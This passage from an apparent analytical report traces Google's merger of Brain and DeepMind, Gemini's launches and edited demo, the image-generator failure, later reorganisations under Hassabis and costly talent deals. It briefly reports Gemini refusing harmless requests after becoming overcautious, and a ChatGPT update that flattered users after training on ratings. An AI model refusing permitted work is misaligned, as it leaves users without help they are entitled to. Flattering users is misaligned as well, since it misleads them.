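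Hassabis told Fortune that it was "getting complicated having two groups", especially because of the compute they needed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). A compute shortage is surprising given outside estimates. According to Sifted, SemiAnalysis, which follows the chip industry, predicted in 2023 that Google would have five times OpenAI's computing power by the end of the year, so half of Google's compute would still have been more than all of OpenAI's.

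But Google also needed its chips for search, YouTube and cloud customers, and a large training run occupies thousands of them for months. So the shortage probably came from how Google allocated its chips. Pichai's later decisions fit this explanation. *Building for our AI future*, his April 2024 note to staff, lists the merger and the unification of Google's machine-learning infrastructure teams as separate changes, and connects only the second with "smarter compute allocation".

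### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai announced the merger a month after Bard opened to the public. In a note to employees, which Google published in Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*, he named Hassabis chief executive of the new laboratory, in charge of Google's "most capable and responsible general AI systems". Dean became chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and would lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series of multimodal models, which work with images and sound as well as text. Google Research lost the Brain team but kept fields such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and responsible AI. It now reported to James Manyika, a senior executive who already ran a group on technology and society.

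Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated". Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described it as a move out of management. Both descriptions are fair, since Dean gained a say over all of Google's AI research but gave up the organisation he had run. Hassabis took charge of Brain's staff, who had worked more closely with Google's products than his own laboratory had.

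In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his staff that the work required greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from Google Brain, joined the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new scientific board, drawn from across the merged groups, to oversee the direction and progress of research. Hassabis was still deciding on its members with Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Shane Legg when he wrote.

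Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT. Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Hassabis that summer whether Google had merged the laboratories in reaction to them. Hassabis accepted the order of events but called the connection "more indirect". He said ChatGPT's popularity had confirmed that AI was ready to leave the laboratory, which called for a different approach to research and products. He also denied that Pichai had simply presented him with the decision, and described a series of conversations among the groups' leaders.

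The same interview suggests that his estimate that Google's groups made 90% of the key breakthroughs comes from the planning of the merger. He and his colleagues looked at a document listing each laboratory's ten greatest breakthroughs, and he thought that together these made up "80–90 percent" of the discoveries behind modern AI. By 2026 he was giving only the higher figure.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

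For much of the previous decade, DeepMind's leaders had sought more independence from Google. They had sold the company to Google in 2014 on terms that covered ethics and military use, and when Google reorganised under Alphabet the following year, DeepMind became a separate Alphabet company. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for greater autonomy because they believed that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build.

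*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised the options that DeepMind's leaders put forward. One was a partial spin-out, in which Google would presumably have kept a stake. Another was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. British charities, for instance, are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. Under such a structure, Google might have kept funding the research and using some of the results without being able to decide alone what happened to AGI.

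Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work, so Google kept the control that DeepMind's founders had wanted to place elsewhere. Google did not publish its reasons, but it had little to gain from agreeing. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Google considered AI central to its future, and it would have had to keep funding DeepMind after giving up control of it.

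DeepMind was in a weak position because it depended on Google for money and compute, and its need for compute was growing. Hassabis also looked for other income. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the 2026 Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, found that Hassabis had secretly set up a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat the mathematician and investor Jim Simons, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). A successful fund could have made DeepMind less dependent on Google, whether or not that was its purpose.

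After the merger, Hassabis gave a different account, telling The Verge that becoming an independent business outside Google "was never the goal or the remit". This is compatible with the Journal's report if "business" means a company that lives off its own sales, since the founders had wanted independent control of a research organisation. But his remark gave little hint that the negotiations had taken place.

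The merger made it nearly impossible for DeepMind to separate from Google. In 2021 Google could still have detached DeepMind without losing its own AI team. After April 2023 the same laboratory employed the people who built Google's main language model, so Google had a strong reason to keep it. The merger also gave Hassabis authority over research that Google could not do without.

### Friction between the two staffs

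Hassabis told The Verge that the two cultures were "a lot more similar" than reporters had suggested, and that combining them had been "surprisingly smooth and pleasant". Earlier in the interview, when explaining why the laboratories had been separate, he called the cultures "quite different". He expected the laboratories to be a single unit by the end of the summer.

The Information reported in 2023 that the hundreds of people working on Gemini, the first joint family of models, had to settle differences on matters ranging from remote work to code. Differences over code are a significant obstacle because training code determines how a model is divided among thousands of chips, how the system recovers when some of them fail and how researchers compare experiments. People who switch to another group's code lose habits and tools built up over years, and they work more slowly until they learn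 the new ones.

Distance made this worse. Many of DeepMind's researchers were in London and many of Google Brain's were in Mountain View, California, eight hours behind, so their working days barely overlapped. Dean said in the 2026 interview that this was "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought the laboratory had handled it well.

Researchers worried most about their freedom to choose what to work on. The Verge's *Google is gearing up for a big culture clash* predicted in May 2023 that the merger would test whether power lay with Google's executives or with researchers whom competitors were eager to hire. Former employees told Sifted that it was unclear what would happen to people whose work was far from any product. A year later, Bloomberg Businessweek spoke to about two dozen employees. Some researchers resented guidelines they felt management had imposed on them, and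 two people described growing fatigue, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

Hassabis may have shared some of these frustrations. The Decoder, summarising a report in The Information, wrote that he was "deeply frustrated" with the merger and the turn towards commercial AI. He had considered leaving Google before the merger, and afterwards made some organisational changes to restore the place of pure research. The report relied on unnamed insiders, and his public remarks from the same period were much more cheerful. He had told Patel that the merger was "fantastic" but challenging. A chief executive has good reasons not to criticise his own reorganisation in public, so his interviews are weak evidence against the insiders' account.

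The evidence for quarrels over publication credit is weaker. *Google*, a newsletter commentary by 94040, claims that researchers had to stop caring who came first in a paper's author list. In machine learning, the first author usually gets most of the credit, which matters to anyone looking for a job. The Gemini technical report partly supports the claim. Google credited it to the "Gemini Team", sorted hundreds of contributors by role and listed the names within each role in random order. No other method would have been much fairer for a project of that size, but it gave young researchers less to show than a paper of their own.

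Google had also begun to restrict publication before the merger. According to The Washington Post, Dean told staff in February 2023 that the company would publish papers on its discoveries only after turning them into products. The merger then brought DeepMind's researchers closer to the products that now took priority.

Keeping the laboratories separate also had advantages that are missing from the arguments for pooling. Google Brain helped invent the transformer, and DeepMind worked out how to divide compute between model size and training text. If managers at one laboratory rejected an idea, it could still find support at the other. Hassabis told The Verge that Google's habit of letting "many flowers bloom" had served it well and suited research, but by 2023 he thought AI had entered more of an engineering phase, in which the company had to choose its bets. If he was right, Google lost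 little by choosing. But the merged laboratory might also turn down the next important idea, and the loss would go unnoticed because nobody would have tried it.

### Gemini 1.0 and its test results

Dean and Vinyals, one from each of the old laboratories, led the technical work on Gemini. The name, Latin for twins, refers to the two groups. According to Mallaby, Hassabis brought in a way of working that DeepMind had taken from the video game industry. TBPN Digest reports that managers moved researchers from their own projects into "strike teams", which worked in a shared codebase towards a defined result. Kavukcuoglu said that exploration had mattered more than team organisation ten years earlier, but that a large model needed "a focused operation".

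Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, in three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, for general use; and Nano, for phones. Hassabis told Patel that it had used roughly the compute that people rumoured for GPT-4, "maybe slightly more". Google's technical report claimed that Ultra beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 tests. The comparison with GPT-4 was closer than that suggests:

| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
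|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), 32 attempts at each | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| The same questions, one attempt at each | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| University-level questions about images (MMMU) | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Choosing how an everyday passage continues (HellaSwag) | 87.8% | 95.3% |

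Google gave the most prominence to the 90.0% score, which was slightly above its figure for human experts. It again took the most common of several worked answers, in this case 32. If too few agreed, the model gave the answer it would have given straight away. Google compared this score on its launch page with GPT-4's 86.4%, which OpenAI had obtained with a single attempt. Gemini's lead shrank to less than three points when both models had 32 attempts, and GPT-4 was ahead when both had one. Google printed all four figures in the technical report, which far fewer people saw than the launch page.

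The public could not use Ultra until February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4's release, and Bard ran on Gemini Pro until then. In December 2023, Syeda Nahida Akter, Zichun Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published an independent test of Pro, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. They found it close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, but slightly worse. With Ultra, the merged laboratory's first joint project had roughly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. That was considerable progress after Bard's weak start in March 2023, but Google hadn't yet overtaken OpenAI.

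### The edited demonstration

A six-minute video caused most of the trouble. It seemed to show a person talking to Gemini while drawing a duck, moving cups around and making hand gestures, with the model watching and immediately answering aloud. Under the video on YouTube, Google said that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Olson, by then a columnist at Bloomberg, reported the next day that there had been no spoken conversation. Google told her that its staff had given the model still images from the footage and written prompts, and had added the voice later.

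The prompts also contained more help than the video suggested. In one scene, a hand silently makes three shapes and Gemini recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors. Google explained in its blog post that staff had shown the model all three pictures together and asked what the person was doing, with the hint that it was a game. Recognising the game from three selected pictures and a hint is much easier than following a moving hand and working out unprompted that it is playing a game.

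Vinyals replied that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that Google had made the video to inspire developers by showing what they could build. Cronica IA's *A Story of Fall and Rise* calls the demonstration fake, which goes too far if Vinyals was right about the outputs. But viewers were left believing that Gemini could follow live video and speech, despite the disclaimer about delays. As with Bard's launch ten months earlier, Google damaged the reception of a working system with promotional material that outsiders could check against facts already in public.

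### What the merger changed

Google Brain and DeepMind agreed to build one model while they were still separate. Vinyals recalled that work on Gemini began in early 2023, and The Information reported on the joint project in March, some weeks before Pichai announced the merger. This timing complicates the best case for the merger, which is that it replaced several training efforts with one large one that produced a model of GPT-4's class within eight months.

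Google Brain and DeepMind might also have finished Gemini as a joint project. But in a project shared by two organisations, each can take back its people and chips when priorities change, and disputes have to go to a common superior, here Pichai. After the merger, Hassabis could settle them. The merger probably made the sharing of people and chips permanent and quicker to manage, and Pichai said in 2024 that it had "helped accelerate" Gemini. Nobody can say by how much, because Google was also buying and building more chips throughout the period.

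The merger did much less for the products. A better model could make Bard's answers more accurate, but Google still had to work out what the chatbot should look like, how quickly it should respond and what people would want it for. The team that ran Bard stayed outside Google DeepMind until Pichai moved it there in October 2024. The merger also didn't give Google its enormous audience, nearly all of which it had before ChatGPT appeared. Hassabis exaggerated when he told Patel that Google had "dozens of billion-user products" into which his laboratory could immediately put its advances. In May 2023, Pichai had counted fifteen products with more than half a billion users.

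## How consumer AI products came under Hassabis

At the merger in April 2023, Hassabis took charge of Google's most advanced models, but other executives kept control of the products that used them. Pichai and Hassabis said the new laboratory would do research to "help power the next generation of our products and services". In a message that did not mention Bard, Hassabis told his staff that they would work closely with Google's product areas, its term for divisions such as Search and Cloud.

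Sissie Hsiao, a vice president who also led Google Assistant, ran Bard. Three weeks before the merger, she had announced that the Assistant team would focus more on Bard, according to Android Authority's *Google restructures virtual assistant team to focus more on Bard* (2023). Her group belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division under Prabhakar Raghavan that also ran search, advertising, maps and shopping. Raghavan's division therefore decided how the public would use the models that Hassabis's staff built.

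### The failure of Gemini's image generator

At the start of February 2024, Google added a feature to its Bard chatbot that generated images from users' descriptions, using Imagen 2, a separate image model from Google DeepMind. A week later, on 8 February, it renamed the chatbot Gemini (SiliconANGLE, *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies*, 2024).

Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate images. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and added people who were not white to pictures of America's Founding Fathers. When The Verge asked for a US senator from the 1800s, some of the pictures seemed to show Black and Native American women, although the first woman to sit in the Senate, who was white, did not take her seat until 1922. Other users found that Gemini would draw a Black couple but declined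 to draw a white one. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

Google had been trying to correct a fault in image models, which learn from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and reproduce or exaggerate any imbalance in those pictures. In 2023 Bloomberg generated thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, and found that women made up about 3% of the judges shown, compared with 34% of judges in the United States.

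A developer can retrain the model on more balanced pictures, which is slow and expensive, or change the request before it reaches the model. The second method is easy in a chatbot, because a language model already expands the user's short request into a fuller description for the image model. The developer can instruct the language model to vary ethnicity and gender whenever the request involves people, so that "a doctor" might become "an Indian woman working as a doctor". OpenAI announced a similar correction for its image generator DALL-E 2 in July 2022, for requests that did not specify race or gender.

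A rule that checks only for missing ethnic terms fails when the context already determines what the people should look like. It will treat "a German soldier in 1943" like "a doctor", because neither prompt mentions ethnicity. The rule needs exceptions for historical and cultural settings and for users who ask for a particular group.

Users posted screenshots in which Gemini appeared to reveal image descriptions expanded with ethnic terms. The screenshots are suggestive but weak evidence, since a chatbot can give a false account of its own instructions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that Google might have been adding such terms, or generating more pictures than it displayed and favouring those of people with darker skin.

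Google's explanation is consistent with her first suggestion but does not confirm it. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also wrote that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had refused harmless requests. He did not say whether "tuning" meant written instructions, further training or both. The refusals seem more likely to have come from training or repeated adjustments, because a fixed instruction would have had the same effect from the first day.

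Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to create pictures of any group, as Gizmodo noted. His denial is believable, because the errors embarrassed the company and served no plausible purpose. Google was still at fault for the launch, since a tester who typed in a dozen historical subjects would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. Sergey Brin told programmers in March that Google had "messed up", mostly through a lack of thorough testing.

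Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models, which placed the fault in his own division's product. But Hassabis had to answer for it on stage at a trade fair in Barcelona on 26 February. He said that Google had applied a well-meant feature too bluntly and hoped to restore pictures of people within a few weeks. Google began to bring them back six months later, in late August, with a newer model, Imagen 3, and at first only for paying users.

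### Whether Hassabis demanded more control

In early March 2024, Hassabis told his staff that they were responsible for building Google's AI technology, while others at the company delivered it to billions of users. He promised that employees across Google would communicate better to prevent further embarrassments. The Information reported these remarks, citing one person who had heard them. Its article said that Hassabis wanted control more than anything else and did not have it.

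More than two years later, The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* went further, stating that after the image failure Hassabis "demanded more control and won it". The article names no source for this. It cites a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson for a different claim, that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top in 2026.

The second half of the sentence is true, since Hassabis did gain control of more teams in 2024. Pichai also connected the failure with reorganisation. In a memo that Semafor published in late February, he called some of Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes along with better testing and launch procedures. But no published document records a demand by Hassabis, and in March, when he did not yet control the app, the remedy he offered his staff was better communication. He may have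 asked for more in private. Pichai may equally have decided for himself that one executive should be responsible for both the model and the chatbot, and the eight months he took to move the app don't suggest that he was giving in to an ultimatum.

### The transfers of April and October 2024

After the merger, some Google Research teams were still building models, a year after Google had announced a single laboratory for that purpose. On 18 April 2024, in his first large change, Pichai moved all of this work to Google DeepMind. He told staff in a note Google published that day that he wanted to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give product areas a single point of access to models for their applications. A product manager adding a writing tool to Gmail, for example, would no longer have to find out which research group had the most suitable model and negotiate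 with it.

He also moved the Responsible AI teams, which study problems such as bias and harmful output, from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where Google built its models. Other teams with similar duties had recently joined the central Trust and Safety department, where Google was investing more in testing. The note does not mention the image generator, but it announces two measures directly relevant to what had gone wrong in February: standard launch requirements for AI features and more "red team" testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system fail.

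On 17 October, Pichai (2024) announced in *The AI opportunity* that Hsiao and the team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, would also join Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The same day, Raghavan left Knowledge & Information to become Google's chief technologist, an advisory post in which he would work with Pichai on technical direction. Nick Fox, a member of Raghavan's leadership team, took over the division. Pichai presented the move as Raghavan's own choice and wrote that the two had been working out how to structure the division "for the Gemini era".

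Hassabis took over the chatbot that competed with ChatGPT, but not Google Assistant for devices and the home. The teams that made that assistant went to Platforms & Devices, the hardware and Android division, as SiliconANGLE's *Google reshuffles product leadership team and two AI units* (2024) also reported.

In January 2025, the teams behind two developer products for Gemini announced that they were joining Google DeepMind too. The products were Google AI Studio, a website where programmers try out Gemini, and the Gemini API, which lets their software call the models. The teams gave much the same reason Pichai had given for moving the Gemini app, that it would shorten the path from research to users.

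### How the move was meant to improve the chatbot

Pichai gave three reasons for moving the app: better feedback loops, faster deployment of new models and more efficient post-training. These are closely related. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it takes much less computing power than the main training, so a developer can repeat it often in response to complaints.

Users of the app might often shorten their question and ask again because the answers are too long. The app team can see this in its records. Researchers then write a test for the problem and add examples of shorter answers to the post-training. They try the new version on a small share of users and release it widely if those users ask again less often. When the app and the model belong to different divisions, the researchers may never see the records or may have committed their time to other work. The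 app team can give the model its own instructions to shorten answers, but then perhaps nobody checks how the model behaves with them.

The image failure was probably a case of this kind, since Raghavan's staff had built a feature on top of another organisation's model. Putting both groups under one leader would not necessarily have prevented it, because the faulty rule was a mistake of judgement and testing that a single team could also have made. But if Hassabis had led both groups, he could not have told his staff that others were in charge of the product.

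Release dates after the move are consistent with the promise of faster deployment. Google presented Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and subscribers to the app got it in May. In March 2025 they got Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day Google announced it. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the reorganisation, because Google released the 2025 model as "experimental", which lowers the standard a product has to meet, and by then had two years of practice in running large models.

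Closer feedback may also make a model flattering if it is trained on users' ratings, because people tend to reward answers that please them. Pichai did not discuss this risk. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered users, and said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A laboratory that owns both the model and the app can correct such an error quickly, but it also has a stronger incentive to make the model flattering, because its chief is now responsible for the number of users.

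### The appointments of Woodward and Kavukcuoglu

Hsiao ran the app under Hassabis for less than six months. Josh Woodward replaced her in early April 2025, as Semafor first reported. Hassabis told staff that the change would sharpen the focus on the app's next stage. Woodward also remained head of Google Labs, which develops experimental products. Labs' best-known success was NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads and can turn them into a podcast-like conversation between two artificial voices. Pichai had opened his October note by mentioning how widely these recordings had spread.

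The choice of Woodward to replace Hsiao suggests that Google thought the app lacked popular appeal. He had shown that a small team could make something people liked and recommended to one another. Hsiao, whose background was in advertising and the Assistant, had turned an emergency response to ChatGPT into an established product. This was also the first change in the chatbot's leadership that Hassabis announced as its head, since Hsiao was already leading the team when he took it over.

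Two months later, on 11 June, Pichai gave a larger task to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, by making him Google's first chief AI architect. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* that Kavukcuoglu would coordinate the future development of products that use AI, as a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. He would move from London to California and remain chief technology officer, still reporting to Hassabis in that role, according to Reuters. Pichai wrote in his memo that Kavukcuoglu would bring models into products more quickly, with closer integration and "faster iteration".

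Kavukcuoglu now answered to Hassabis for building the models and to Pichai for getting them into the rest of Google. This helped because the person coordinating the products knew what the next model would be able to do. The arrangement also shows that Hassabis was not in charge of AI throughout the company. If he had been, Pichai would not have needed to create a separate reporting line for this work. Hassabis also began to hand over some of what he did control. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the start of this to roughly the same summer.

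### What Hassabis did not run

By mid-2025, Google had divided its AI work among at least seven executives:

| Area | Executive in charge |
|---|---|
| Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and developer tools | Demis Hassabis |
| Coordination of AI across Google's products | Koray Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai |
| Search and its AI features, advertising, maps and shopping | Nick Fox |
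| Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to businesses | Thomas Kurian |
| AI chips and the systems that connect them | Amin Vahdat |
| Android, Chrome, Google's own devices and their home assistants | Rick Osterloh |
| Google Research | James Manyika, with Yossi Matias as its direct head |

AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, reached more people than the Gemini app. Google introduced them to all American users in May 2024, and a year later Pichai said that they reached 1.5 billion people a month, while the app had 400 million monthly users. The summaries ran on a version of Gemini, but the search division designed them and decided when they appeared. The division also took the blame for their mistakes. When AI Overviews advised people to put glue on pizza, soon after the launch, Liz Reid, the head of Search, published an explanation and listed the fixes. In his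 October note, Pichai credited the product to Raghavan and his team.

Journalists often described Hassabis's job more broadly. In December 2025 Olson wrote in *Google's chess master is working on AI's killer app* that he "runs Google's AI efforts". The Information had called him Google's top artificial intelligence executive in 2024. That description is easier to defend, because nobody else at the company had as much influence over its models, but he did not decide how Search used them, what Cloud charged for them or how many chips Google made.

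The clearest description of Hassabis's post is in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he and Pichai published the day he gave it up. It lists what passed to Kavukcuoglu in August 2026: the development of Gemini models, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Hassabis there called the laboratory the "AI engine room of Google", which describes the arrangement better than most press accounts do. After April 2024, Fox, Kurian and Osterloh all had to get their main models from Hassabis. They still decided what to make with those models, but he could greatly affect their products by building a better model or by finishing one late.

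## Working like a startup inside Google

So many of Google's products relied on Hassabis's laboratory that its speed affected the whole company. Hassabis compared its habits to a startup's, but Lichtenberg reports that he also wanted to bring back the "shipping culture" Google had ten to fifteen years earlier, when it took "calculated risks" and released products quickly. Google may well have been quick in those years, but it was not a startup. It employed about 32,000 people at the end of 2011 and 72,000 at the end of 2016, and its advertising income already paid for its experiments.

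### How often Google released a new Gemini

Release dates are the easiest part of the comparison to check. The table gives the date each main Gemini model first appeared in Google's release notes for programmers (Google, 2026). It follows the Pro models because Google released only one version of the larger Ultra, and the Flash models are smaller and cheaper.

| Model | First release to developers | Days since the previous model | Status | Stable version |
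|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | – | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 April 2024 | 118 | Preview | 23 May 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | 302 | Experimental | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 | Experimental | 17 June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | Preview | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | Preview | None by early September 2026 |

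The average interval is 160 days, but the intervals do not shrink steadily, and the longest began in April 2024, a year after the merger. If only whole version numbers count, Google started a new generation about once a year both before and after the reorganisation, though it added substantial updates in between. PaLM 2, which Google announced three weeks after the merger, came thirteen months after PaLM. The first Gemini 2.0 model, a Flash, came out 364 days after 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro came 342 days after that.

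But developers outside Google got access to the models much sooner than before. They waited eleven months for PaLM, until March 2023, about two months for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and not at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro. These shorter waits are the best evidence that the laboratory had learned to "ship things really quickly", as Hassabis put it.

Google gained some of that time by releasing models, including 2.5 Pro, as experiments or previews. It may change or withdraw such models at short notice, so they are risky to build a business on. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro after 111 days without releasing a stable version. Startups often release products this way, and so did Google when it was younger, keeping the "beta" label on Gmail for five years.

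Counting every entry in the notes would greatly exaggerate the pace. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears five times in twelve weeks: as an experiment, as the same model with billing, in two revised previews and as a stable version. Version numbers are also an unreliable measure, because Google changed how it assigned them. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) points out that 3.1 Pro was the first Gemini language model with a ".1" in its name, whereas earlier updates within a generation had raised the number by 0.5.

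Google's release dates also don't establish whether it was gaining on its rivals, which had shortened the time between their releases too. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025.

### Brin's return and the sixty-hour week

In 2023, after the emergency meetings of the previous December, Sergey Brin started coming to the office three or four times a week. He discussed new AI research with employees every week and took part in some hiring decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Fortune (2025). Google's first Gemini paper listed him as a core contributor. Hassabis told Fortune that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", while Larry Page helped with strategy. Pichai said nothing could motivate engineers more than having a founder beside them "sweating out the details of the model", according to The Mainstream's *Sundar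 Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company*.

A founder can also get decisions made that would take other people months. Brin and Page together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet's shareholder meetings. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, Brin said that an internal page listing the AI tools Google's engineers could use to write code had put Gemini on the forbidden list. He argued with the people responsible and finally asked Pichai to deal with it. Brin could go straight to the chief executive, but the story suggests that everyone else still faced a long chain of decisions, and rules that a company of fifty people would be unlikely to have.

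In February 2025, Brin wrote a memo to the employees who worked on Gemini. Ma's *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (2025) summarises it from a New York Times report. Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called sixty hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". He wrote that the final race to AGI was on and that Google could win it but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He complained that a small number of people did the bare minimum and demoralised the others. AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025) quotes his warning that those who worked much more than sixty hours "can burn out or lose creativity".

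Sixty hours over five days is twelve hours a day. Brin based the figure on his own experience and cited no data. The memo did not change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office. But employees could hardly treat the memo as ordinary advice when it came from a founder who helped decide whom to hire. Many of them worked in London, where the law limits most employees to an average of 48 hours a week unless they sign an opt-out.

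Eighteen months later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) drew on interviews with three current engineers and one former employee of Google DeepMind. One engineer had been "pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time". The engineer said people drove themselves hard because they felt they had to catch up, but that constant crunch time usually doesn't work well and "people do burn out". Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

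Google did not dispute the long hours in its reply. But four anonymous people cannot show how common burnout was in a laboratory of thousands, and discontented employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The account is still credible, because the engineer's working week matched Brin's recommendation exactly.

The same engineer praised Brin as "incredibly hands-on" but had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. The former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". A Google spokesperson answered that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and covered both time zones. Hassabis also ran Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that DeepMind set up in 2021. The Next Web reports that he started a "second workday" there at about ten at night.

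### Hiring the founders and leaving the company

Noam Shazeer had left Google in 2021 after its executives refused to release his chatbot. He returned in August 2024 with Daniel De Freitas, his co-founder at Character.AI, and some of the startup's researchers. Google also licensed Character.AI's technology, and the startup's investors were to be paid for their shares, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). The Wall Street Journal later put the cost at about $2.7 billion. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI under its former general counsel, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Google made Shazeer a technical leader of Gemini alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

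In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over a company's shares or its assets. Buying the shares brings the whole business, including the contracts, the debts and the employees the buyer does not need. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer offers jobs to the founders and the best researchers and pays the startup for a non-exclusive licence, so the startup can keep using its technology and license it to others. The startup can pass the money on to its investors and remains a separate company, but it loses the people who made it valuable. *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), a review by the law firm Torys, explains that companies once hired whole teams mainly to salvage something from failed startups and now use the method for deals worth billions.

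The main attraction of these deals is speed. American law requires companies to notify the authorities of mergers above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026) and usually to wait thirty days before completing them. The rule covers purchases of voting shares or assets, and companies argue that job offers and a non-exclusive licence are neither. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told MLex (2026) that in the companies' view "they don't have to file with us at all". The agency may therefore learn of a deal only when it is complete and hard to reverse. Ferguson's colleague Mark Meador said that the agency could still investigate, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

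Britain's competition authority went further in 2024, when it examined a similar deal between Microsoft and the startup Inflection. It treated the deal as a merger but cleared it because it was unlikely to reduce competition substantially, according to the summary of its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Computer Weekly reported that the authority also said acquiring a team with the relevant knowledge might count as a merger even without other assets.

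Google had not bought Character.AI, but families who blamed the startup's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides, sued both companies. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Google used the method again in July 2025 with Windsurf, whose software helps programmers write code. OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. The purchase failed partly because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired, and Google announced a deal on 11 July. Google paid about $2.4 billion, took no stake and hired Windsurf's chief executive Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of employees, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025).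 Cognition, another coding startup, bought the rest of Windsurf three days later.

Google told Fortune (2025) that the new staff would work on agentic coding, in which a model plans and carries out programming tasks largely by itself. In November, only four months after hiring the team, it launched Antigravity, an agentic coding tool built on Gemini 3. The tool's usefulness depended on the model, however, and one of Nolan's engineers said that Google had neglected Gemini's coding abilities from that same summer.

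Together the two deals cost about $5.1 billion. Shazeer and Mohan had built their teams in startups, and Google paid startup prices to get them, a way of being entrepreneurial that only a very rich company can afford.

### Bonuses and non-competes

Google also spent heavily to keep its existing staff. One engineer told Nolan that some employees received large retention and equity bonuses, and that Google had earlier raised pay when Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers.

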